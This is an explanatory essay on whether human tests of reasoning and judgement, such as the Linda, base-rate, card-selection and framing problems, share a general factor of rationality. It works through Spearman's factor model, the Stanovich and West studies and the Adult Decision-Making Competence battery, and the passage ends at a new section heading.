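# Is There a General Factor of Rationality? How Tests of Reasoning and Judgement Correlate, and What the Correlations Mean

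## What rationality tests measure and what a common factor is

Psychologists study human judgement largely with short problems that have a defensible right answer and a tempting wrong one. Such a problem is a rationality test if it is scored against a normative standard, which is a rule of logic, probability theory or decision theory that defines the right answer. Many people err in the same direction on these problems, and psychologists call such a systematic departure from the standard a cognitive bias. Many biases are known, but it is much less clear whether people who avoid one tend to avoid the others and, if they do, whether a single underlying trait explains why. That trait, if it exists, would be a general factor of rationality.

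Suppose Anna takes two of these tests. In the first, she correctly works out how likely it is that a patient with a positive test result is ill. In the second, she chooses between two public health programmes, then reverses her choice when the same programmes are described in different words. She has passed the first test and failed the second. Should a psychologist who had seen only her first answer have expected her to pass both? We can't tell from Anna's results alone, since anyone can make a lucky guess or a careless mistake. We need to know what the tests are, and then how scores on them correlate across many people.

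### Normative standards

Hahn (2026), in *Human Rationality in Research*, describes the normative standards as "yardsticks" that scholars built bit by bit: logic in antiquity, probability theory and decision theory from the seventeenth century onward. A yardstick for judgement is an odd one, though. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, compare the student of judgement with a student of perception, who can set the size an object seems to have against the size it has. An uncertain event mostly has no correct probability to look up, because two people who know different things may reasonably give it different numbers. What probability theory supplies is a set of constraints on how one person's numbers fit together. Someone who thinks rain more likely than snow must also think "no rain" less likely than "no snow". So a psychologist can mark a pair of judgements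 as wrong without knowing anything about the weather. (Which rules deserve this authority, and whether some of them are too demanding, is a matter of dispute.)

Philosophers and psychologists distinguish two kinds of rationality. Epistemic rationality is holding beliefs that fit the available evidence, and instrumental rationality is choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, given those beliefs. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, in *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?*, an essay for Big Questions Online, describes the first as concerning what is true and the second as concerning what to do. A choice based on a false belief will often miss its goal, but a person could in principle be good at one kind and poor at the other, for example by weighing evidence well and then choosing inconsistently. Stanovich also points out that the instrumental notion is narrow because it takes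 a person's desires as given, so someone who consistently pursued monstrous aims would count as rational.

The formal standard for choice is expected utility theory. To calculate an option's expected utility, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The rational choice is the option with the highest total. People whose preferences obey certain axioms behave as if they were maximising expected utility, even if they don't do the calculation. One of these axioms, transitivity, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C.

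### Five tests and their right answers

The Linda problem is probably the best known. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Respondents are asked whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The right answer is "bank teller", because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In general, P(A and B) ≤ P(A) for any A and B. Tversky and Kahneman gave this choice to 142 undergraduates, and 85% picked the conjunction. They argue that people judge probability by resemblance, and that Linda looks more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller.

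Anna's first test was one of base-rate neglect, the habit of giving too little weight to how common something is before the evidence comes in. In Stanovich's version, a virus infects 1 person in 1,000. The test for the virus detects every infection but also gives a false positive for 5% of uninfected people. The question is how likely it is that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has the virus. The most common answer is 95%, but the correct answer is about 2%. Among 1,000 people, one is infected and tests positive, while about 50 of the other 999 test positive by mistake, so only about 1 in 51 people who test positive has the virus. Bayes' rule, the part of probability theory that governs how evidence should change a belief, gives the same figure: 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02.

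The selection task, which Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, tests logical reasoning. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible faces are E, K, 4 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The correct answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. There is no need to turn over the 4, tempting as it is, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number. According to *Wason Selection Task*, a set of university lecture slides, 5 out of 128 people chose E and 7 in an experiment from the 1970s, and 42 chose E alone. People do better, according to the slides, when the rule connects things that go together in everyday life, such as sealed letters and the stamps they need. The logic is the same in both versions,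 so a low score on the card version may partly reflect the use of letters and numbers.

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball. What is the price of the ball? Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, quoted in the blog post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, attribute the pull of the wrong answer to the way the sum "separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents". The problem is one of three in the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* as a measure of the ability or disposition to resist reporting the first response that comes to mind. Arithmetic determines the right answer, but the problem is used to test rationality rather than algebra because the sum is easy and people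 who get it wrong seem not to have checked their answer.

Framing, the test that Anna failed, concerns choice. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. Under Program A, 200 people will be saved; under Program B, there is a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. 72% chose A. A second group read that under Program C, 400 people will die, and that under Program D, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. In this group, 78% chose D, although C is the same as A and D the same as B. Either choice can be reasonable, because each program saves 200 people on average and a person may reasonably like or dislike risk. The normative standard is only that the preference should not change with the wording, so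 a single answer cannot be wrong. The original experiment showed an inconsistency between two groups, and testing Anna requires giving her both versions.

By subject matter, the Linda and virus problems are epistemic and framing problems are instrumental. The card task is also epistemic, since it is about looking for evidence that could show a belief to be false. The bat-and-ball problem fits neither category well.

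The standards behind these tests are closely related. Errors in logic also violate probability theory, as Hahn notes, and probability is a component of decision theory. Hahn warns against inferring that the corresponding skills must be related too, because tasks that are the same within a formal framework may differ so much in other respects that researchers would not expect the same mental process behind them. Her example is Bayesian inference, which the visual system may perform automatically but which a person given a written scenario has to perform deliberately. Only people's test scores can show whether the skills are related.

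### Correlation and Spearman's inference

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1, a person's score on one test predicts her score on the other exactly. At 0, the scores have no linear relationship. Below 0, high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other. Suppose that half of all people pass the virus problem, half pass the framing problem, and the two results correlate at .40. Then 70% of those who pass the first will pass the second, compared with 50% of people in general. If Anna passed the first, a psychologist would be right to expect her to pass the second, but such predictions would be wrong three times in ten.

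With more than two tests, each pair has its own correlation. If all the correlations are positive, so that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. The English psychologist Charles Spearman found one when he compared children's schoolwork with the sharpness of their senses. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, reports six measures for boys at a preparatory school, 22 of whom took music lessons: their rank in Classics, French, English and mathematics, their ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart (pitch discrimination), and their musical talent. Every pair correlated positively. The weakest correlation, .40, was between pitch discrimination and musical talent, the two measures one would expect to be most closely related. Musical talent correlated more strongly with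 Classics, at .63.

This oddity illustrates the evidence that persuaded Spearman. If a special musical sense lay behind both the ear for pitch and the talent for music, those two should have correlated more strongly with each other than either did with Latin and Greek, but they did not. Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that whatever else goes into each branch is peculiar to it. He named the shared element general intelligence, and psychologists since have called it g. He put off the question of what it consists of, and acknowledged that so broad a law needed far more evidence than he had. Twenty-two schoolboys are a very small sample. But any argument for a general factor of rationality has to make the same kind of inference, from a pattern of correlations to an unobserved cause, using a different set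 of tests.

### The one-factor model

A factor is an unobserved variable that a researcher posits to explain why scores on several tests correlate. In the simplest model there is just one. Put every test on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, and do the same for the factor F. Each person's score on test A is then

score on A = a × F + a part specific to A

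and likewise for test B, with b in place of a. The number a is the loading of test A. It equals the correlation between the test and the factor. The specific part takes in everything else that moves the score, including skills that only this test requires and sheer error of measurement. The model's one strong assumption is that the specific parts are unrelated to F and to one another.

The central equation follows in a line or two. On this scale the correlation between A and B is the average, over all people, of the product of their two scores. Multiplying out gives four terms. Three of them contain a specific part, and those average to zero by assumption. The fourth is a × b × F², and the average of F² is 1. Hence

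correlation between A and B = a × b

If A has a loading of .8 and B a loading of .5, the two tests should correlate at .8 × .5 = .40. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance (the square of its standard deviation) that the factor explains, which is 64% for A and 25% for B. If a person scores one standard deviation above average on A, the best guess is that they will score .40 of a standard deviation above average on B. The correlation is lower than either loading because A predicts the factor imperfectly and the factor predicts B imperfectly.

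With two further tests, C and D, whose loadings are .6 and .4, the same multiplication fills a whole table.

| | A (.8) | B (.5) | C (.6) | D (.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (.8) | – | .40 | .48 | .32 |
| B (.5) | .40 | – | .30 | .20 |
| C (.6) | .48 | .30 | – | .24 |
| D (.4) | .32 | .20 | .24 | – |

In practice researchers have only the correlations and must calculate the loadings from them. Three tests are enough for this. The square of A's loading is (.40 × .48) ÷ .30 = .64, so the loading is .8. With a fourth test, researchers could refute the model, because it then implies more than the signs of the correlations. Tredoux (2025) explains in *A Gaggle of Gs* that if a single factor is at work, the columns of the correlation table are multiples of each other, leaving out the diagonal. A's correlations with C and D are .48 and .32, and B's are .30 and .20. A's are 1.6 times B's in both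 cases, which is the ratio of their loadings, .8 ÷ .5.

Spearman's data on schoolboys come fairly close to the pattern that one factor would produce. Pitch discrimination correlated with Classics, French, English and mathematics at .66, .65, .54 and .45, and musical talent correlated with the same subjects at .63, .57, .51 and .51. Dividing the first series by the second gives 1.05, 1.14, 1.06 and 0.88. With one factor and perfect data, all four ratios would be equal. A good fit of this kind justifies the description "one factor", though theorists still disagree over whether a factor has to be a single thing in the mind.

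The equation also shows that a general factor can be weak, so the size of the loadings matters as much as the number of factors. If ten tests each had a loading of .3 on a single factor, every pair would correlate at .09. That factor would account perfectly for the positive manifold but explain only 9% of the variance in each test, and knowing that Anna had passed one test would hardly change a forecast about the next.

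### The four possible answers

Rationality tests might share no variance at all. The correlations between them would then be close to zero, and we could not use Anna's success with the virus problem to predict how she responds to framing. The psychologist Predrag Teovanović gives a reason to take this possibility seriously in *Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, arguing that what counts as rational depends on the environment as well as the person. Since particular biases arise in different environments, Teovanović argues, we should not expect them to be highly related to people's general capacities and habits.

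Alternatively, all the tests might share one factor. The correlations would then resemble those in the table above, apart from chance variation, and a right answer on any test would raise a person's expected score on every other test by an amount that depends on the loadings.

Suppose instead that the Linda and virus problems correlated at .60, that two tests of consistent choice also correlated at .60, and that every correlation across the two pairs was .10. All the correlations are positive, so there is a positive manifold, but no single set of loadings can reproduce them. Two slightly correlated factors could, one for judging probabilities and one for choosing consistently. If there were several factors of this sort, we could infer a good deal from Anna's first answer about how she handles other probability problems, but very little about her choices. The factors could also separate tests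 with numbers from tests without them, rather than epistemic from instrumental rationality.

The remaining possibility is that there is one factor and it is only intelligence. Researchers cannot tell this from the correlations among rationality tests alone, because the table would be identical whether F was rationality or g. They also have to measure intelligence and see how much of the correlation it leaves unexplained. If g correlates at .8 with test A and .5 with test B, it accounts for their whole correlation of .40, leaving none for a separate rationality factor to explain. If g correlates at only .5 with A and .4 with B, it accounts for .20, and the other .20 must come from something else.

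Spearman had to make a correction of the same form for age. In one of his groups, the children with finer senses appeared less intelligent, with a correlation of −.39 after he corrected for measurement error. Both measures were related to age, and when he removed its influence the correlation became +.41. He conceded that the group was too small for either figure to be strong evidence, but the reversal shows that a third variable can change the sign of a correlation. With rationality tests the obvious third variable is intelligence, and Frederick himself presented the CRT as a measure of "one type of cognitive ability".

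## Deciding what correlated errors would show

Stanovich and his colleague Richard West compared people across rationality tests because psychologists disagreed about whether human beings are irrational. Hundreds of experiments had found that typical answers fell short of normative standards. Some psychologists took this as evidence of irrationality, while others believed that the participants had reasoned well and that something else explained the shortfall. In *Individual differences in reasoning*, Stanovich and West (2000) describe four alternative explanations. Participants may have made a passing mistake, as people do when briefly distracted. The problem may have required more memory or processing power than they had. The psychologists may have judged the answers by the wrong standard. Or the participants may have understood the question differently and answered it well as they understood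 it.

Any one of these could be true of a given test, but together they can excuse nearly every mistake. Kahneman complained that defenders of human reason recognised only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". Stanovich and West wanted evidence that could distinguish good excuses from bad ones. The debate had mainly been about the most common answer to each problem, but Stanovich and West asked who gave the other answers and how those people did on other tests.

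### Slips of attention

Suppose that everyone is a competent reasoner who goes wrong only when attention lapses. In the one-factor model, this means that F is the same for everyone, so people's scores differ only because of error. Anna's lapse on the framing problem would not change her chance of a lapse on the Linda problem. Correlations between tests, and between items of the same test, should then all be close to zero. If they are clearly positive, momentary lapses cannot explain all the errors.

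Lance Rips and Frederick Conrad had argued this way about deductive reasoning in 1983, and economists had a similar dispute. Defenders of rational markets conceded that people make mistakes but held that the mistakes are random and cancel out. Richard Thaler replied that many mistakes are systematic, and that systematic mistakes don't cancel out.

The inference is sound, but it rules out only independent lapses, and lapses can share a cause. A student who is bored throughout the session will be careless on every page and score low on every test, even if she is perfectly able to reason. Stanovich and West count only transitory lapses as slips and classify lasting deficits as limits on processing power. An hour of boredom fits neither category well. So a positive correlation shows that some influence on people's answers lasts at least as long as the testing session. That influence could be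 reasoning skill, intelligence or willingness to try.

### The 1998 experiments

Stanovich and West tested the prediction on university students in *Individual differences in rational thought* (1998) and summarised the results in a later article. In the first experiment, about 180 students took four tests. One was Wason's card task. Another used syllogisms in which logic and belief conflict, such as "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Conclusion: Whales walk", which is valid though its conclusion is false. A third consisted of statistical reasoning problems, such as whether a car buyer should trust a large survey of owners or one friend's heartfelt advice. In the fourth, students had to judge the quality of arguments regardless of their own opinions.

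The second experiment, with nearly 530 students, left out the card task and added four others. In one, students had to work out from a table of counts whether two things were related. In another, they had to test a hypothesis without changing several variables at once. The other two measured biases: outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew, and "if only" thinking, which is judging a bad outcome more harshly because a better one is easy to imagine.

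Stanovich and West measured cognitive ability with the Scholastic Assessment Test (SAT), the American university admissions exam, which loads highly on g. The table gives each test's correlation with SAT scores. High scores on the last three tests originally meant more error, so the signs of their correlations are reversed here. A positive correlation therefore always means that students with higher SAT scores tended to do better on the test.

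| Test | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | .47 | .41 |
| Card task | .39 | – |
| Statistical reasoning | .35 | .38 |
| Argument evaluation | .36 | .37 |
| Detecting a relationship | – | .24 |
| Testing a hypothesis | – | .22 |
| Avoiding outcome bias | – | .17 |
| Avoiding "if only" thinking | – | .21 |

Stanovich and West report correlations of .25 to .40 among the reasoning tests, and considerably higher ones after correction for measurement error. A single factor with loadings of roughly .5 to .6 would produce the uncorrected correlations, but several related factors could too. At least one pair of tests correlated below .25. The philosopher David Hitchcock (2000), reviewing Stanovich's book *Who Is Rational?*, notes that every pair in the first experiment correlated at the .001 level of significance except statistical reasoning and argument evaluation.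 With 180 people, a correlation of about .24 reaches that level, so the correlation for this pair must have been lower.

These results are hard to explain by random slips. They also suggest that intelligence is only part of what the tests share. If SAT scores were the only link between syllogisms and the card task, the two should correlate at .47 × .39, or about .18, which is below the reported range. Stanovich and West found that scores on various tasks still correlated after they controlled for cognitive ability. But some of the remaining correlation may reflect intelligence that the SAT doesn't measure.

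Limits on processing power explain some of the errors. A composite of the seven tests in the second experiment correlated with SAT scores at .55, so the two shared about 30% of their variance, and they would probably share more in a sample with a wider range of ability than university students. But some students of below-average ability for a university solved each problem, while among students in the top quarter on ability, 56% made the conjunction error on the Linda problem and 82% failed a version of the card task. Limited processing power presumably doesn't explain why so many of these students missed that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

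Two well-known biases did not fit the pattern. The false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their opinions, was unrelated to ability. Overconfidence, measured by comparing how sure people are of their answers with how often they are right, was almost unrelated to it. These may be failures of rationality that intelligence does nothing to prevent, or psychologists may have been wrong to call them failures.

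### Using ability to choose between norms

Stanovich and West took the second possibility seriously because of an idea in a 1974 paper by Paul Slovic and Tversky. If a norm is correct, people should be more inclined to accept it the better they understand it. Slovic and Tversky tested this idea with the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which people should ignore any circumstance in which all their options turn out the same. They used choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais, in which many people violate the axiom. After reading arguments on both sides, participants found the case against the axiom at least as persuasive as the case for it, and they did not tend to change their choices to comply. That counts against the axiom, or at least against applying it to those choices.

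Explaining a norm can help people understand a problem, but Stanovich and West also used the understanding people already had. They assumed that abler and more reflective people understand a problem better on average. Their argument starts from Spearman's positive manifold, the finding that scores on cognitive tests almost always correlate positively with one another. This offers a way to check the scoring of the Linda problem, whose right answer experts dispute, against tests such as vocabulary, whose answers nobody disputes. If the Linda problem is scored correctly, scores on it should correlate positively with scores on the other tests. If the correlation is negative, someone has probably picked the wrong norm, or else the problem has more than one defensible answer. A zero correlation is weaker evidence of the same thing.

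Critics of the standard norms had already relied on this kind of reasoning. Wetherick, who spent decades attacking the usual interpretation of the card task, wrote in 1971 that the task would deserve investigation if the people who turned over the card that could falsify the rule were more intelligent. He said he had seen no evidence that they were. Stanovich and West found some using a version about travel destinations. The 17 students who chose the right cards had an average SAT score of 1270, against 1187 for the 197 who didn't, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. The first group was small, but the difference was statistically significant.

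The Linda problem gave a similar result. Several critics argue that people reasonably take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist", because the other option mentions feminism. On that reading, the popular answer violates no rule. Tversky and Kahneman had tested this by changing the option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The error rate fell from 85% to 57%, so the wording explains some of the errors but far from all. When Stanovich and West gave the original problem to 150 students, the 121 who made the error scored on average 82 SAT points lower than the 29 who avoided it. If more intelligent people were more likely to adopt the critics' reading, we would expect the students who made the error to have the higher scores.

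A comparable objection to the framing problem is that "200 people will be saved" leaves room for saving more later, while "400 people will die" does not. Programs A and C would then differ after all. Stanovich and West gave both versions to the same students, most of whom chose consistently, and the consistent students had the higher ability scores. (On some other framing problems, ability made no such difference.)

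This evidence makes the standard norms more plausible, but the correlations with admissions exams may show only that some people are good at working out what examiners want. The exams, the Linda problem and the card task all reward people who take a question literally and set aside what they know about ordinary conversation. Stanovich and West accept that more able people are better at stripping a problem of its context, but they consider this a real advantage because technological societies often demand it and measures of analytic intelligence predict success at work. Those are reasons to value the skill, but they don't show that someone has reasoned badly if they follow a hint in the Linda problem that would be normal in conversation.

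The size of the gap also depends on how a problem is posed. When the card task was about whether beer drinkers were over 21, most students got it right and the gap in ability shrank to about a third of a standard deviation. With a rule about which sales a shop manager must approve, it was close to zero. Stanovich and West infer that ability matters most when a quick, intuitive response conflicts with the right answer. If they are right, a weak correlation with ability doesn't necessarily indicate a bad norm, because intuition may have led nearly everyone to the correct answer.

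### The base-rate reversal

The hardest test of the argument from ability came from problems like the one Anna solved. Stanovich and West gave students a version about an HIV test with the same numbers, so the correct answer was again about 2%. The students who answered above 90% had *higher* cognitive ability than those who answered below 10%.

They also did better on other problems that depend on statistics. In problems like the one about the car, students who gave the seemingly naive answer about HIV relied on general statistics the most, and those who gave the textbook answer relied on them the least. If Anna had been one of these students, her success on the virus problem would have been a reason to expect her to do worse on other problems.

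The same thing happened with a problem about a hit-and-run accident involving a cab. In the city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time says that the cab was Blue. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it was Blue as (0.15 × 0.80) ÷ (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20), or about 41%. Students who relied on the witness and answered above 70% were more able than those who came close to 41% or relied on the proportion of cabs. Explaining the textbook reasoning did little to change people's answers to either problem.

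Another study, *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?* (Stanovich and West, 1998), required no arithmetic. It asked students which facts a doctor would need to tell whether a patient with a red rash had a disease called Digirosa. Bayes' rule requires the base rate of the disease and also how common the rash is among people without it. Across two experiments with over 900 students, those who saw the relevance of rashes in people without the disease had higher ability and reasoned better on other tests, but those who saw the relevance of the base rate did not. Stanovich and West point out that experts have also disagreed much more about using base rates than about the other requirement.

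There is at least a case for giving up the textbook answer to the cab problem. A company's share of the city's cabs need not equal its share of night-time accidents, and a witness's error rate might change with the mix of cabs on the road. These objections don't apply to the HIV problem, where the person is chosen at random. There are about fifty false positives for each true one, so 95% is wrong however many clever students give that answer.

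The HIV problem's wording and scoring are a better explanation and may account for much of the reversal, but this has not been established. Stanovich and West found that the pattern partly reversed when they removed the term "false positive rate", which some students had perhaps misunderstood. They also scored every answer below 10% as Bayesian, so a student who merely repeated the 5% false positive rate or the infection rate of 1 in 1,000 from the question would have got the same credit as one who worked out the answer. Stanovich and West doubt that the students with low answers used Bayesian reasoning. Hitchcock complains that Stanovich's book never explains the result satisfactorily.

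So the sign of a correlation can show that something is wrong with a test without showing what. Researchers also don't always treat a missing correlation as a warning. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) report that myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence in favour of one's existing opinions, has very little relation to intelligence, yet they describe avoiding it as a rational thinking skill. That is reasonable, because there are good independent arguments for weighing evidence fairly. But the justification then comes from those arguments rather than from correlations, and the same ought to hold for false consensus and base rates.

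### Gigerenzer's objection

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks much of the supposed irrationality comes from researchers' choice of norms and questions. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), he argues that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning, including overconfidence, do not violate probability theory.

Part of his case draws on the frequentist view that a probability is the proportion of cases in which something happens. Linda is one woman, so on this view there is no proportion to misjudge, and the rules of probability need not apply to a judgement about her. When researchers ask about a group of women instead, far fewer people make the conjunction error. Stanovich and West confirmed this and found that the differences in ability largely disappeared as well.

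This shows that people understand the rule better than the original problem suggests, but it does not make the original answer right. Suppose one lottery ticket pays $10 if Linda is a bank teller, and another pays $10 only if she is a feminist bank teller. The first pays whenever the second does, so it would be a mistake to pay more for the second, whatever one thinks probability means. The frequentist objection is therefore weak when applied to someone who actually believes the conjunction is more likely, though it still matters how many of the 85% believed that.

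Gigerenzer's other point, about the environment, is more damaging to some tests. Suppose someone judges which of two cities is larger by asking which is more famous, and this works 80% of the time. She is right to be 80% confident. She will look overconfident on a quiz that a psychologist has filled with little-known large cities, but those questions don't represent the world in which she learned the rule. Stanovich and West agree that unrepresentative questions cause at least part of the overconfidence that experiments find, but they reply that life also presents people with such questions. A talented school musician who arrives at a conservatory has to revise her opinion of herself, and if she doesn't, she may persist too long with the wrong career.

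They also reply more broadly to the claim that evolution would have weeded out bad reasoning. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, which is not always what serves the person who carries them. Their example is contraception, which people use to pursue their own ends at the expense of reproduction. A habit of thought that was useful to our ancestors could therefore still lead someone to choose the wrong pension.

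Some work counts against Stanovich and West's side of the dispute. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed that the popular choice in the card task, the vowel and the even number, can be the best way to gather evidence if people treat the rule as a hypothesis about what usually happens. According to Hahn, such evidence has since reshaped the psychology of reasoning, and researchers now often understand performance on the classic logic tasks as reasoning about probabilities. She adds that one cannot assess a simple rule of thumb without describing the environment in which people use it. A laboratory test with a single answer key omits that description.

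### What a wrong norm does to the correlations

These disputes matter to the search for a general factor because they determine which answers earn a point. The four tests A to D described earlier share a single factor, and their six correlations average .32. If the psychologist has the wrong norm for D and marks every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right, D's correlations with the other three tests keep their size but turn negative, and the average of all six falls to .07. A researcher who looked only at that average would conclude that the tests have almost nothing in common.

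The one-factor model still fits perfectly after this mistake, because D's loading just changes from .4 to −.4. It is a bigger problem if people disagree about what the question means. Suppose half the sample reads D as intended, and the other half reads it in a way that makes the opposite answer correct. D then correlates with test A at .32 in the first half and −.32 in the second. If the two halves have similar average scores, the correlation in the whole sample is about zero, and D appears to measure nothing.

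Bad norms can also create a factor. Suppose that three tests require unrelated skills, but each gives credit only to people who take the wording literally. If literal reading correlates at .6 with the score on each test, every pair of tests will correlate at .36, close to what Stanovich and West found among their reasoning tests. A researcher could easily mistake the resulting factor for rationality. If only two tests share a mistaken norm, they will correlate positively with each other and negatively with everything else. The HIV and cab problems, scored by the textbook, might do that in a larger battery, and a researcher could take them for a distinct style of thinking at odds with the rest.

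If psychologists give credit on each test for whichever answer more intelligent people prefer, every test will correlate positively with intelligence by construction. The tests will tend to correlate with one another for the same reason, so a positive manifold among them would be no evidence of a general factor. Psychologists therefore have to justify the norm for each test before they see who meets it.

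## Choosing the tests

Even if psychologists agreed on the norm for every test, nobody could take them all. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (2023) reviews 108 studies and lists 41 biases that researchers have measured in individuals. The list omits some familiar biases, such as the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. There are about 4.5 million ways to choose a battery of six tasks from those 41. A factor summarises the correlations within one battery, so two researchers who choose different tests may find different factors even if they test the same people and make no mistakes.

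### The six tasks of the A-DMC

Some of the best-known evidence for a single factor comes from the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery (A-DMC). Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published a version for young people in 2005, and the adult version with Wändi Bruine de Bruin in 2007. *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) defines this competence as the ability to follow normative principles when making decisions. According to *Validation of the Adult Decision-Making Competence in Slovak students* (Bavolar, 2013), the tasks cover four skills: judging how likely things are, judging how much outcomes matter, combining the two, and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge.

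Two tasks concern the value of outcomes. In *resistance to framing*, people rate their preference between two options in 14 problems, and later do so again with the options reworded. A sample problem in UBC Sauder's *Adult - Decision Making Competence* concerns a pesticide that threatens 1,200 endangered animals. Option A saves 600 for sure, while option B has a 75% chance of saving 800 and a 25% chance of saving none. As with the framing problem that Anna failed, people lose marks only if their ratings change with the wording. *Resistance to sunk costs* has ten stories about money or effort that people can't get back. In one, a diner has ordered a big dessert, is full after a few bites and would rather not eat any more. The right answer is to stop, because the restaurant will charge for the dessert either way.

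Two more tasks concern beliefs. In *consistency in risk perception*, people estimate the chance that they will have a car accident in the next year and, separately, the chance that their driving will be accident-free. The two numbers should add up to 100%. Other pairs test the rule behind the Linda problem. For example, nobody should think death in a terrorist attack more likely than death from any cause. In *recognizing social norms*, public opinion determines the right answer, rather than logic or probability theory. People say whether it is "sometimes OK" to do each of 16 undesirable things, such as stealing, and estimate how many out of 100 people their age would say it is. The score is the correlation between a person's estimates and the proportions of the sample who said so.

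*Applying decision rules* tests how well people combine beliefs and values. Respondents see ratings of five DVD players and pick the one that suits a customer who, for example, insists on a "Very High" rating for brand reliability. The task has no tempting wrong answer, so it mainly requires careful reading. For *under/overconfidence*, people mark 34 statements true or false and give their confidence in each answer, from 50% to 100%. The score is 1 minus the absolute difference between their average confidence and the proportion they got right. Someone who gets 60% right with an average confidence of 60% therefore receives full marks, as does someone who gets every answer right with 100% confidence.

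*The heuristics-and-biases inventory* classifies only three of the six tasks as bias tasks: framing, sunk costs and overconfidence.

### One factor or two

Parker and Fischhoff gave the youth version to 110 men aged about 19 in a long-term study of drug abuse. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff gave the adult version to a community sample aged 18 to 88, about three-quarters female. Both studies used seven tasks, one of which the researchers later dropped. Bavolar gave the remaining six to 508 Slovak students, and Liang and Zou (2018), in *Validation of Adult Decision-Making Competence in Chinese college students*, gave them to 364 Chinese students. The table shows each task's loading when the researchers extracted a single factor.

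| Task | US young men (2005) | US adults (2007) | Slovak students | Chinese students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to framing | .67 | .48 | .69 | .67 |
| Recognizing social norms | .44 | .40 | .55 | .55 |
| Under/overconfidence | .62 | .35 | .27 | −.11 |
| Applying decision rules | .63 | .80 | .75 | .80 |
| Consistency in risk perception | .29 | .49 | .71 | .39 |
| Resistance to sunk costs | .39 | .23 | .72 | .33 |
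| Variance explained | 25.1% | 30.1% | 40.5% | 27.8% |

All but one of the loadings are positive, though the percentages in the last row make the factor look stronger than it is. They appear to come from principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of their total variance as possible. Even if seven tests had nothing in common, the best weighted sum would capture at least one-seventh of the variance, or 14%. The average correlation among the six surviving tasks is easier to interpret, and it was .14 in the 2005 study and .21 in the 2007 study. If half of all people passed each task, a correlation of .21 would mean that people who passed one task had about a 60% chance of passing another, compared with 50% for people overall.

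Some of the 2007 correlations also depart from the one-factor pattern. Under the one-factor model, framing and sunk costs should correlate at .48 × .23, or about .11, but they correlated at −.01. Social norms and sunk costs should correlate at .40 × .23, or about .09, but correlated at .23. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff reported a second factor, which captured another 16.1% of the variance. Social norms, sunk costs and the discarded seventh task belonged to this factor, and the other four tasks to the first. As Bavolar points out, this division doesn't match anything in the design of the tasks. It doesn't separate judgements from choices, accuracy from consistency, or any of the four skills from the rest.

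Age may be part of the explanation. In the 2007 sample, older people resisted sunk costs better (a correlation of .28 with age) but resisted framing worse (−.20), which would lower the correlation between the two tasks. But controlling for age, as Spearman did with the schoolchildren, raises that correlation only from −.01 to about .05. Samples with a narrow range of ages are also inconclusive, because framing and sunk costs correlated at .35 among the Slovak students but at .04 among the Chinese students.

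Parker and his colleagues have been cautious about claiming a single factor. In 2018 they acknowledged that both original studies had yielded more than one factor, and explained that they could not interpret the extra factors clearly with so few tasks. They tested the one-factor model on 416 new participants aged 19 and 214 aged 30, and it fitted well in both groups, although sunk costs had no significant loading among the 19-year-olds. They still described the question of further dimensions as an important challenge. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, however, counts the 2007 study among those that suggest a single factor.

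Good fit is weaker evidence when tasks correlate weakly, because a model's errors are then usually small too. Here the average correlation was only .13 among the 19-year-olds and .15 among the 30-year-olds. Bavolar's exploratory analysis of the Slovak data pointed to one factor, yet the two-factor model from 2007 also fitted those data well. That model fitted Liang and Zou's data well too, even though their exploratory analysis had sorted the tasks into two groups quite different from those in the 2007 model. In larger Chinese samples, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring decision‐making competence in Chinese adults*, found support for one factor. Six weakly correlated tests don't provide enough information to choose between these models. A factor generally needs about three tests to be well defined, so a battery of six could hardly reveal more than two.

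### Adding four bias tasks

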